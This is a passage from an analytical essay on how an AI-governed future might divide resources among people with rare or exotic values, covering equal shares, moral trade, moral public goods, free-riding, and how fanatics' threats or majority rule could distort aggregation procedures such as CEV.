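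Equal shares also spends only 45% of real city budgets on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024), so cities need another rule for spending the rest. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects in the Swiss city of Aarau, ten more than the usual method would have. The same paper finds that equal shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects.

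Peters and colleagues note that with more general preferences and costs, there may be no budget in the core. These models assume that the city can carry out any set of projects it can afford, so they don't cover disputes like the one over the Temple Mount.

### Permanent minorities

The legal scholar Lani Guinier argued that a majority with no fear of losing has little reason to consider a minority's interests, and that a fair system should let the minority win some of the time. She supported cumulative voting, which lets people put several of their votes on one candidate. If 100 voters have five votes each and must fill five seats, a minority of 17 can give 85 votes to one candidate. The other 83 voters have 415 votes, or 83 for each of five candidates, so they can't stop the minority from winning a seat.

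This works much less well for very small minorities. Suppose everyone in the galaxy example had two votes to divide between the near and far resources. One exotic person could put both votes on the far resources, but would still lose even if just three of the 99 mundane people put one vote each there.

Christiano's *Political Equality* bases equal political power on a theory of egalitarian justice. He argues elsewhere that democracy loses some of its authority over a group that is persistently outvoted, because it no longer treats that group's interests as equal in a way its members can see. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* goes further, arguing that majority rule itself conflicts with political equality. In his view, people in the majority have more power because so many others vote the same way, even though each of them has only one vote.

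One reply is that an equal say was never meant to bring equal success. Two chess players start with the same pieces, so losing doesn't give either one grounds to call the rules unfair. Success can also come without power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the opinions of the person sitting nearest. Two of the three members then always agree, so Zelig never loses a majority vote, although he has no influence. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side? (2023)* examines the harder question of whether members of a permanent minority have less power than members of the majority, or only less success.

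*How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”* defends a position between these views. It holds that permanent losers need a voice, meaning a reasonable chance to make a difference through public argument, and that the majority must justify its decisions to them. On this view, fair voting rules aren't enough on their own, but permanent losers don't need to win a fixed share of votes.

Being heard helps a minority less when a decision is permanent, and McGann's case for majority rule is weaker then too. Under CEV, a minority could at least make its argument before the decision. But if 99% of extrapolated people remained unpersuaded and the majority decided everything, the utilitarians would get no galaxies despite a fair hearing.

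## Whether trade and shared goals can make up for small numbers

A minority that loses every vote may still have something the majority wants, such as a small share of Earth that it could trade for distant galaxies. This trade could give a rare value far more resources than its number of supporters would suggest.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term to mean trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, but eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to charities that fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering, and Paul gets several hundred extra dollars a year to the poor just by changing his diet.

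People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both like. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then think the two original donations had the same net effect as giving $500 to their own side, and would prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's charity.

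Moral trades are still rare, apart from deals between politicians. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped Ralph Nader supporters in swing states swap votes with Democrats in safe states. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to cancel out donations to opposing parties, but it closed before arranging any trades.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has really stopped eating meat. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which Paul himself may not know. An AI carrying out CEV could remove much of this difficulty if it could work out what each person would have done without the deal.

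### Sharing resources without dividing them

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes the most hopeful case for a minority with exotic values. In this scenario, most people have fairly ordinary moral views and turn the Milky Way into a utopia by their own standards, while a smaller group of total utilitarians settles all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups get almost everything they want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could lead to this outcome even if one group were much smaller.

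People could also trade based on differences other than location. Some might want planets with mild climates, while others only need energy from stars. Impatient people could exchange many resources later for a few now. People who dislike risk could trade away a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both. Suppose one person cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they divided the galaxies equally, each would get half of what they wanted, but if they filled every galaxy with people who were both blissful and wise, each might get nearly all of it.

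As in the vegans' deal over farming, a small group can get such a combination through trade only if the majority gives up very little. Utilitarians who owned a millionth of all resources could persuade everyone else to treat digital minds better only if this used up less than about a millionth of everyone else's resources.

### The forecast in *Stratified Utopia*

Nardo's forecast that mundane values will get the region around Earth and exotic values the rest depends on four premises. Nardo gives each a rough probability:

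- **Efficient allocation (75%):** resources go to the values that care about them most.
- **Value composition (50%):** mundane and exotic values dominate, with comparable influence, when humanity divides the cosmos.
- **Resource compatibility (45%):** the two types of value still want different resources at that time.
- **Persistence (30%):** the division lasts.

Multiplying these gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3, or about 5%. Nardo calls the multiplication naive and could easily be persuaded to change the result. The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the probability of its premise given the earlier ones. Otherwise the true probability could be higher, because some events would support several premises. An early division, for example, would leave mundane values less time to become linear, and an AI that enforced the division could also make it last.

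The second premise may also be stronger than the forecast needs. If people with mundane values had no use for distant galaxies, a tiny minority with exotic values could get them in exchange for almost nothing. Comparable influence matters only if the majority wants those galaxies too, but in that case the third premise is doubtful.

Nardo expects efficient allocation under several procedures, including markets, bargaining and CEV. Nardo argues that even in a war, each side would use most of its strength to fight for the resources it valued most. A commenter on the essay thinks a real war would be more likely to end with one side taking everything. The commenter seems right, at least if the winner has any use for the loser's territory.

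The division's persistence gets the lowest probability. It could last without anyone to enforce it if galaxies are easier to defend than to conquer. Otherwise, the people who own nearly all the matter in the universe might eventually decide to take Earth too. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that a deal would be easiest to make before the first ships leave. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, is 110 million light years across, and distant settlers could cheat and then destroy any inspectors. The parties could send ships to separate regions, or they could agree on one mixture of projects for every ship to carry.

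Nardo also considers dividing the future by time, giving mundane values the first million years and exotic values everything after that. This would suit a person who only wants to enjoy the next few weekends, but it would be terrible for a believer who wants a holy city to last forever, or for parents who want their distant descendants to live as they did.

One commenter complains that the essay seems to work backward from an appealing future to arguments that it will happen. Nardo accepts this as fair. The commenter's more serious objection is that some people's utopias are worse than nothing by other people's standards. One person may think wild nature is full of horrible suffering, while another thinks living in a world managed entirely by AI would be torture.

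Nardo replies that people who want to end suffering in nature usually care about the amount of suffering, so distant galaxies matter far more to them than Earth does. Nardo admits to having no good answer for someone who cares only about whether any suffering exists on Earth, but thinks such people are rare. The commenter still objects that people who hate wild nature and people who think it has value in itself both already exist, and at least one group will lose.

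It's also unclear who would get to stay on Earth. Another commenter asks whether anyone who wanted to live for ever would have to leave. Nardo finds this plausible as part of a bargain, unless people with mundane values didn't mind having immortal neighbours. Someone who wanted to live for ever and stay in their home town would be competing with their neighbours for the same place.

### When several groups want the same galaxies

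A utilitarian can get galaxies while giving up little in return if the current owner mainly wants a house by the sea, but trade is much harder if the owner wants to fill them with copies of themselves. If both sides of a trade have linear values, meaning they value each additional galaxy as much as the last, whoever gives up a galaxy loses its full value.

Tomasik illustrates this with one faction that wants to maximize paperclips and another that wants to maximize staples. If the paperclip faction is twice as powerful, a compromise might give it two-thirds of all resources. But it would be just as happy with a two-thirds chance of winning everything, so neither side gains from the deal. Both could gain if somebody invented a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The staple faction could then offer to make some of these in return for more than a third of the resources.

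People whose values look similar may be especially poor trading partners. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Claudia can probably make a useful deal with either of them, but Annie and Bob can't worship both gods at once. Similarly, a utilitarian who wants to create serene minds might gain more by trading with a football fan than with a utilitarian who wants to create ecstatic ones.

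The potential benefit of trade to altruists therefore depends on how many other people have linear values. Cosmic values are unusual today, and altruists are unusually likely to hold them. But reflection or great wealth could make linear values, including selfish ones, more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess that if 1 in *N* people are altruists, then about 10 in every *N* people with roughly linear values will be altruists. If all altruists have linear values, this implies that about a tenth of all people do.

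Suppose altruists are one in a million people, everyone starts with an equal share, and people with saturating values sell all their galaxies to people with linear ones. If all the buyers can afford the same number, the altruists end up with about 200,000 galaxies instead of 20,000. That is still only 0.001% of the total, and the altruists may disagree about how to use it.

Small groups might do better by trading early. People who still lack good homes and medical care might sell a claim to a galaxy cheaply. Once those people have everything they need on Earth, any linear wishes they still have, for which twice the resources are twice as good, will determine the price.

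Some people would refuse even a deal that gave them a fair share. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With half the matter in the universe, this person could achieve only a quarter of the maximum value. Fighting for all the matter with a 50% chance of winning would achieve half the maximum on average, so the person would prefer that to the deal. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

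Sacred values cause a different problem. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred matter in return. An offer of a thousand galaxies might therefore insult the groups disputing the Temple Mount, but they might be willing to discuss access to another holy place.

### What a weak faction can get

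Tomasik's main example is a race between two factions to build the first artificial general intelligence, whose winner will control the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to eliminate the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so if each has a 50% chance of winning, its expected score from fighting is 50.

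The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and to preserve some of every species. The ecologists might consider this outcome 60% as good as total victory. Each side would then score 60 for certain. The deal works because both sides can satisfy their most important wishes first.

In Tomasik's account, the terms of a compromise depend on power, because a faction has no reason to accept less than it could expect from fighting. He recognises that this conflicts with the common intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but sees no way to avoid it. CEV would weight people equally instead of by their chances of winning a fight, which would help groups that are large but weak, but not groups that are simply small.

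Tomasik also works out a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. If the two sides bargain by Nash's rule, and the ecologists lose almost nothing by giving up a little, the welfarists get about 34 instead of the 20 they could expect from fighting. Under the same assumptions, a faction with a 1% chance would get about 6. A faction with a one-in-a-million chance would get about 0.06, which is over 500 times what it could expect from fighting but still almost nothing.

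A tiny group could do far better if its values are saturating, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy them. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. She would have a very small chance of gaining control of the whole future, but a compromise could easily include one copy of everyone who wanted one. Trade would insure such people against getting nothing, and everyone else would give up very little.

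### Bans on what a minority values

Owning galaxies is of little use to utilitarians if the law forbids them to do what they want there. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, most people could ban activities or goods that they don't especially value but that a minority values highly. For example, if most people find enormous populations of digital minds distasteful, they could ban them everywhere and lose nothing, because they never planned to create any. Utilitarians who wanted their galaxies mainly to create such minds would lose most of the value of owning them.

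If the majority's distaste is only slight, the utilitarians might be able to pay for an exemption. But the majority would then have a reason to propose more bans in the hope of more payments. Ord describes a smaller version of this problem, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. At some point this becomes extortion. A constitution could prevent it by letting people use their own galaxies as they liked, but then the majority couldn't ban truly terrible things either.

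Trades can also harm the values of people who take no part in them. If the majority sells its galaxies to utilitarians, both sides may be pleased, but anyone who wanted the stars left untouched will think the universe has become worse. Ord doubts that such harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views took part in trade, since many trades would also please outsiders. His argument is less reassuring for a group too small to buy many galaxies itself.

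### Things that everyone wants a little

People can also gain by giving up things that only they want in order to pay for something they all want. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this idea to the far future. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming. The term comes from Paul Christiano, and Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman.

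Suppose a million people own one distant galaxy each. They can fill their galaxies with simulated copies of themselves or with happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Without an agreement, they will all make copies. But if they all agree to create happy civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

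This is a far larger gain than two people with linear values can usually get by trading. Even if they found a project almost perfect by both their standards, each would at most double what they got from using half the resources alone. A hundredfold gain would require one project nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

Forethought's main model gives each person the utility function

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

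Here *x* is what the person spends on basics such as food, shelter and ordinary luxuries, *y* is what they spend on copies of themselves, and *g* is everybody's total spending on "consensium", Forethought's name for a good that they all value. Spending on basics has diminishing returns, while the value of the other two goods rises linearly with spending. Total wealth is $100 trillion and, except in the first scenario, 10 billion people share it equally.

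| Scenario | Basics | Copies of oneself | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With equal shares, each person has $10,000. Each dollar spent on copies adds 0.025 to a person's utility. A dollar spent on basics adds more than that until the person has spent $400 on them, so without coordination each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. Nobody buys consensium, because a dollar's worth adds only 5 × 10⁻¹² to the buyer's utility.

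If all 10 billion people agree to contribute together, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion of consensium. This adds 0.05 to the person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. Everyone therefore stops buying copies and cuts their spending on basics to $100. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

The agreement needs a huge number of participants because each person values a dollar's worth of copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of consensium (0.025 divided by 5 × 10⁻¹²). If 4 billion people each contributed a dollar, each person would gain only 0.02 in utility, less than the 0.025 they would get by spending their own dollar on copies. Forethought is very unsure what the real ratio would be, but considers a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible. At a ratio of 5,000, a group of 8,000 people could gain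 by funding a shared goal.

This model greatly strengthens the argument from mixed values. Billions of people with a faint wish for happy civilisations could devote almost all their resources to them, even if no one would have given up a single galaxy when acting alone. Forethought suggests that the difference between very selfish and very altruistic people might then matter less than which goals they share. But this requires the wish to be linear, or at least slow to saturate, and surveys have not shown that it is.

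### Free-riding

The model has a free-rider problem because each person would do even better by spending their own money on copies while everyone else paid for consensium. Economists have long proposed contracts that take effect only if enough people sign, but Forethought doubts that these would work.

If a contract requires everyone to sign, one stubborn or confused person can stop it. If it requires only 90%, everyone has a reason to hope they will be among the 10% who don't pay. Forethought models 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. Each can sign a contract to pay $1 if at least 900 people sign. Reaching 900 signatures would be worth $9 to each of them, but in the model this happens only about a third of the time.

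Larger groups can do better, because each dollar a person pays brings more contributions from others. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1% as much as their own, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. But if they value it only 0.001% as much, the chance of success falls to 0.001%, even though each person would still get $900 worth of benefit for $1.

Advanced technology could make free-riding easier. Someone who expected a contract to provide a shared good could alter their own mind to stop caring about that good, and nobody would then ask them to contribute. The organisers could respond by promising to include everyone who had ever cared about it, but people might alter their minds before the organisers made that promise.

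Forethought also discusses a more speculative solution called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many distant beings who make decisions much as we do. A person's choice to pay for a widely shared good, or to free-ride, is then evidence that those beings will do the same, so free-riding is no longer attractive. This solution depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and it helps a rare human value only if many of those distant beings share it.

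For now, Forethought prefers governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for. It recognises that a minority may then pay for things it doesn't care about while the goods it prefers get no funding. This arrangement therefore does little to help a group too small to win votes.

### When sharing power doesn't help

The result also depends on whether people give more to moral causes when each dollar does more good. Some people might give 5% of their income regardless. Coordination makes consensium cheaper for them, but they don't spend more on it. Forethought thinks this resembles how people behave today, since people who learn that some charities are extremely effective rarely spend less on themselves as a result.

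Spreading wealth more widely can even reduce spending on shared goals. Suppose 1,000 people share 10,000 units of resources equally. Each wants only 1 unit for personal use, and values a unit of the shared good 1/2,000 as much as that personal unit. If everyone gave up their personal unit, the 1,000 extra units of the shared good would be worth only half as much to each person as what they gave up. So they use 1,000 units for themselves and spend 9,000 on the shared good. A dictator with the same preferences would use 1 unit and spend the other 9,999 on the shared good.

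If people can't coordinate, concentrated wealth has a similar advantage under several other kinds of preferences with diminishing returns, because only one person's private wishes have to be satisfied first. That is a poor argument for dictatorship, since the dictator might not care about the same things as everybody else.

### Better off without a share

In Forethought's coordinated scenario, all 10 billion people stop spending money on the copies they valued much more than consensium. Their personal projects get no resources, yet everyone is better off by their own standards. People may therefore have no reason to complain when one of their values loses its whole share, provided they also care about what replaced it.

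A small group of utilitarians might be delighted with this. If they made up a millionth of the population and used only their own share of wealth, they would achieve about a millionth of what was possible by their standards. If they thought consensium was 10% as good as their ideal, and 99% of all wealth was spent on it, they would achieve almost 10%, nearly 100,000 times as much. Even if they thought it was only a ten-thousandth as good, they would still do about 100 times better than with their own share.

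But the shared goal might be something they thought worthless, such as leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves. People might also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to their nation 100 times as much as consensium. This person would gain more from an agreement with 1 billion fellow nationalists than from one with 10 billion people around the world.

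Rare values are most at risk when their holders don't care about the shared goal. Suppose 1% of the people in the model want only basics and shrines to a god nobody else worships, and they value spending on shrines as much as others value spending on copies. Without coordination, each of them scores 260, like everyone else. If the other 99% vote for a tax that leaves each person $100 for basics, each worshipper's score falls to 10. Exempting them would lower everyone else's score only from 505 to about 500, but anyone who wanted to avoid the tax could then claim to worship the same god.

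## Values that aim to harm others, and threats

A sect that only wants shrines to its own god burdens other people little, but an equally small and sincere sect could want unbelievers to suffer. If the diversity of humanity ensures weight for every kind of value, it ensures weight for the second sect's values too. Under some procedures, the cruel sect would even get far more influence than the harmless one.

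### How hatred turns into bargaining power

One such procedure is the parliamentary version of CEV, in which each person's delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, assumes that the delegates represent people perfectly, so that bad extrapolation can't be to blame for the result. A tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. The bargaining then goes like this:

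1. The fanatics' delegates think that even a few votes for the maximum punishment give it some chance of happening, so they will vote for it unless they get a better offer.
2. The heretics' delegates also believe in that chance, and would accept a great deal to remove it.
3. The fanatics would rather have a lesser punishment for certain than a tiny chance of the maximum.
4. The heretics' delegates therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment, and since they make up almost the whole parliament, it wins.

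The heretics could easily have outvoted the fanatics, but their delegates don't know that the lottery is imaginary. The lesser punishment could still be appalling, because the only limit on it is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years.

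A reviewer of the post thought a smaller example would have been clearer, such as five people, one of them a sadist, deciding about cake and spanking. The other four would each imagine a one in five chance of being spanked, and might give up their cake to avoid it.

In the note he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky put the problem into numbers. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If an ordinary person scores 0 for nothing at all, 1 for Heaven and −100 for Hell, then a lottery in which everyone else would choose Heaven is worth

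0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Because this is slightly worse than nothing, the other 99% would accept a deal that gave them nothing, as long as the 1% left them in peace. Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% could "steal the entire future".

However, −0.01 is only the worst deal the majority would accept, and a bargain might leave them much better off. Suppose that the 1% would be as happy to have all the resources for harmless purposes as to create Hell, that they get nothing from other people's Heaven, and that half the resources would produce half a Heaven. Nash's rule, weighted by head count, then gives them 2% of the resources, about what it gave the harmless minority in the galaxy example. But if Hell is 1,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, they get 11%, and if it is 9,900 times as bad, they get everything. For a group of one in a million to get everything, Hell would have to be about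 a trillion times as bad, and a superintelligence might be able to create one that bad.

The more harm people want to do, the more the others will give up to prevent it. Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, point out that this was harmless in Bostrom's original model, where the delegates represent moral theories. Hardly anyone believes in a moral theory that demands the suffering of other moral theories. But among billions of people, some will want others to suffer.

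Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to bargain from a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. His concession also weakens Arbital's assurance that small groups such as vegans could bargain to protect what they care about.

It is unclear how many people would still be cruel after reflection. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, including "money burning" games, in which some people make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. Burning a stranger's money is much less cruel than wanting them in Hell, and many people who believe in eternal punishment might change their minds if they learned that no god had ordered it. But people can think wrongdoers deserve to suffer without believing in any god, and the problem arises even if the parliament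 includes only a few such people.

### When a majority faces no resistance

Removing the imaginary lottery would stop tiny groups from extracting concessions but leave minorities with less protection. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Many voting rules meet the Condorcet criterion, which requires them to choose any option that beats every other option in a one-on-one vote. An AI following any such rule would hurt the 49%, even though the majority only weakly wants this.

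In ordinary politics, a majority that mildly wished to persecute nearly half the population would probably drop the idea, because acting on it could start a civil war. A superintelligence could carry out the persecution without any risk to the majority. Majority rule has a fairly good record in some countries, but that record may depend partly on minorities' ability to resist, so it is weak evidence about how majority rule would work in an AI.

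Adding up utilities can also let one unusual person decide the outcome. In Cederborg's example, Bob gives the highest possible score to one design for a future AI and the lowest to every other design. If the procedure equalises the variance of people's utilities, it has to stretch Bob's scale enormously, because nearly all his scores are identical. With 10²¹ possible designs, his favourite would end up about 32 billion points above the rest. If the satisfaction of 8 billion ordinary people rises evenly from the worst design to the best, getting the worst instead of the best would lose them only about 28 billion points in total. The procedure would therefore choose Bob's favourite even if it were the worst possible design for all of them.

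Another proposal keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, meaning options that make somebody better off and nobody worse off than without a superintelligence. A commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post illustrates this with nine heretics, one fanatic, a button that can make twenty cakes and another that tortures people. Each heretic gains 1 point per cake he gets. The fanatic gains 1 point for each cake he gets but loses 1 for each cake a heretic gets. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, each heretic gains 1 point and the fanatic gains 2, so nobody suffers, though the split is hardly fair.

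Cederborg replies that some fanatics would not accept cake as compensation. Another of his characters, also called Bob, thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no such AI than let an unethical one decide humanity's fate. Every possible action then makes either Bob or a heretic worse off, so the delegates have no actions to vote on. The commenter doubted that Bob's view would survive extrapolation, but one such person among billions would be enough to rule out every action.

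People with harmless values could cause the same deadlock. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Long ago, builders took the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which later fell too. Intef believes that anyone who can use the stones to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Most people would be happy with either temple. But if both men would rather have no AI than one that doesn't rebuild their preferred temple, no action is acceptable to both. A procedure that avoids such deadlocks must therefore sometimes override sincere and harmless values.

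Seth Herd, another participant in the discussion, thinks developers are more likely to build AIs that follow instructions than AIs that act for all humanity. Cederborg answers that the first kind may lead to the second. Arbital recommends CEV only for a project's second AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate dangers.

### Counting only concern or consent

Cederborg proposes giving each person some control over which of other people's wishes about them count. For anyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates, it should ignore other people's preferences about that person unless they are concern for the person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI counting them. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer threaten the heretics with the maximum punishment, so the heretics would have no reason to accept a lesser one.

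Cederborg concludes that an AI can't both do what a group wants and give individuals meaningful influence over which wishes about them it adopts. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, but everyone else would prefer that he stopped liking it. They agree about everything else, and nobody has any opinion about personal autonomy. An AI that did what the group wanted would make Dave stop liking it, but under Cederborg's rule it would have to leave him alone.

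The rule works well for most parents. A mother's wish for her grown son to be healthy counts because it is concern for his well-being. Her wish for him to take over the family farm counts if she thinks he would be happier there, but if she only wants to keep the land in the family, her wish counts only if he approves. An AI that understood her motives could tell which case applied. A baby can't approve of anything, but most of what parents want for babies is for the babies' own good.

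The rule is harder to apply to religious duties. It doesn't affect a believer's wish to fast or pray, because that wish is about himself. A wish that his neighbours should fast requires their approval, unless he wants it for their sake. Some persecutors have been concerned for heretics' well-being in this way, believing that punishment would save their souls. Extrapolation would remove this wish if the belief was false. But a father may think that a pious life is better for his daughter whether or not it makes her happier, in which case the AI's designers have to decide what "well-being" means. Cederborg says that any common-sense meaning would solve the original problem, which is more plausible for torture than for piety.

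The rule excludes wishes that target other people, but it still counts wishes that could harm them as a side effect. For example, the wish to build the Third Temple would count because it mentions a building and no people, even though granting it could devastate millions of Muslims.

How the AI treats utilitarians' wishes depends largely on how it classifies them. Wanting more happy people to exist and wanting to prevent miserable lives are both concern for other people's well-being. But utilitarians also think it is right to make one person worse off if others gain more. Suppose they want to give Steve's galaxy to a billion happy settlers. If the AI classifies this as a preference about Steve, he can refuse, and the AI will ignore a typical utilitarian judgement. If it classifies this as a preference only about the galaxy, Steve's protection doesn't cover anything he owns.

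### Sincere malice and strategic threats

Fanatics who sincerely want heretics to suffer would hurt them even if nobody offered anything to make it stop. Someone making a strategic threat, by contrast, gains nothing from the harm itself. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

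CEV offers some protection against Alice, since the AI could see that she doesn't really want to hurt animals. But if she expected the AI to check, she might try to make herself sincerely cruel beforehand. Under democratic allocation, there may be no AI to examine anyone's motives. If everyone owned two galaxies and could do anything with them, anyone could threaten to fill theirs with suffering minds.

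People with exotic values are especially easy to threaten. Alice needs only some resources of her own to threaten someone who cares about suffering everywhere, whereas she can threaten a man who cares only about his village only if she is able to harm the village. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

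If people do carry out threats, even a few could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose Nadia thinks a galaxy full of torment is 100 times as bad as a galaxy full of happiness is good. If people use 99% of the galaxies for happiness and 1% to carry out threats, the total by her standards is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and she would prefer an empty universe. Someone who weighs pleasure and pain equally would reach the same total if the same resources could produce 100 times as much pain as pleasure.

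The problem is worse for people who think there is a limit to how much good a future can contain but no limit to how much bad. On this view, once the future has reached that limit, more happiness can't make up for any further suffering.

Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, but isn't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them. Few people have published research on the subject, partly because drawing attention to threats might encourage them.

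### A selfish majority

People can also do terrible harm without malice. In Arbital's example, the 90% who want to own artificial people don't hate their slaves but care too little about them to give up the pleasure of owning them.

Cederborg's rule would not stop them. It protects only those whose wishes the AI extrapolates, and the artificial people would not exist yet when the AI did so. Arbital instead relies on the project's contributors, whose veto is part of a three-stage procedure:

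1. If the contributors' extrapolated selves approve of everyone's CEV, the AI acts on it.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever in people would act unilaterally and without concern for others if it had unchecked power. The contributors can approve or reject this version too.
3. If they reject both, the AI shuts down safely, and its makers think again or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

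The AI would ignore the contributors' hopes that rejecting the first version might lead to one they liked better, so that they would reject only what they found truly horrible. Arbital defends the second stage by arguing that the people who lose influence have no good grounds for complaint, since they can't object to others acting unilaterally against them if they would have done the same.

This procedure would probably stop a parliament that had agreed to torture heretics. It would stop the slave owners only if the contributors were kinder than the majority. Larger contributors have more weight, so a few rich funders who liked the idea of owning slaves might approve the result. A veto could also block moral progress. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who look at what their own CEV would produce and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle.

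The second stage could also exclude people who aren't selfish. Arbital describes those it would leave out as people who, with enough power, "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". A total utilitarian with unlimited power would care about everyone's welfare, but might fill the galaxies with happy minds without extrapolating anyone's volition. A missionary might likewise convert the whole world for its own good. If failing to extrapolate others' volitions is enough for exclusion, both would lose influence. If people must also fail to care about others' welfare, the utilitarian and the missionary would keep their full weight, and a well-meaning tyrant might too.

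### What else a filter removes

Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum of utilities. A sadist's other preferences would still receive full weight. In Harsanyi's view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't require anyone to help one person hurt another.

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) explains why theories based on satisfying wants need to "launder" people's preferences, or clean them up before counting them. If only the amount of utility matters, these theories can't distinguish between what a starving person gains from food and what he gains from indulging his sadism. CEV already does some laundering, as when it drops Fred's murderous hatred of Steve, but it does so by Fred's own standards. A fanatic who approved of his own cruelty after full reflection would keep it unless someone else's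 standards ruled it out.

Harsanyi's filter would keep most of the harmless values discussed so far, from attachment to a valley to the wish for a trillion happy people. Its effect on competitive desires is less clear. A man who wants more galaxies than his neighbour would be satisfied if the neighbour lost some, which looks like envy but is also an ordinary wish for status. Retribution is also difficult, because many people want murderers to suffer and regard this as justice, and the fanatics would say the same about heretics.

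A stricter filter would exclude every "external" preference, meaning a preference about what other people get. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses external preferences alongside moral, altruistic and antisocial ones. One reason to exclude kind wishes as well as cruel ones is to avoid double counting. If Tom and his ten relatives all want Tom to be happy, an AI that includes all their wishes counts his happiness eleven times but a hermit's only once.

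But almost everything that makes total utilitarianism exotic is a wish about other people. If an AI excluded all external preferences, a utilitarian's vote would cover only her own life, and nobody could use their vote to protect animals or future generations. Mundane values would be mostly unaffected, though parents could no longer use their votes to help their children. The population diversity claim would therefore fail completely for altruistic exotic values, however many people held them.

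Counting only happiness would have almost the opposite effect. An AI that maximised total happiness would carry out the utilitarian's plan, but it would count a believer's wish for a shrine to outlast her only if granting it made somebody happier. Sadists would still benefit if they enjoyed their cruelty enough. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* suggests that even someone who ultimately wants to maximise happiness may usually do best in practice by satisfying people's preferences.

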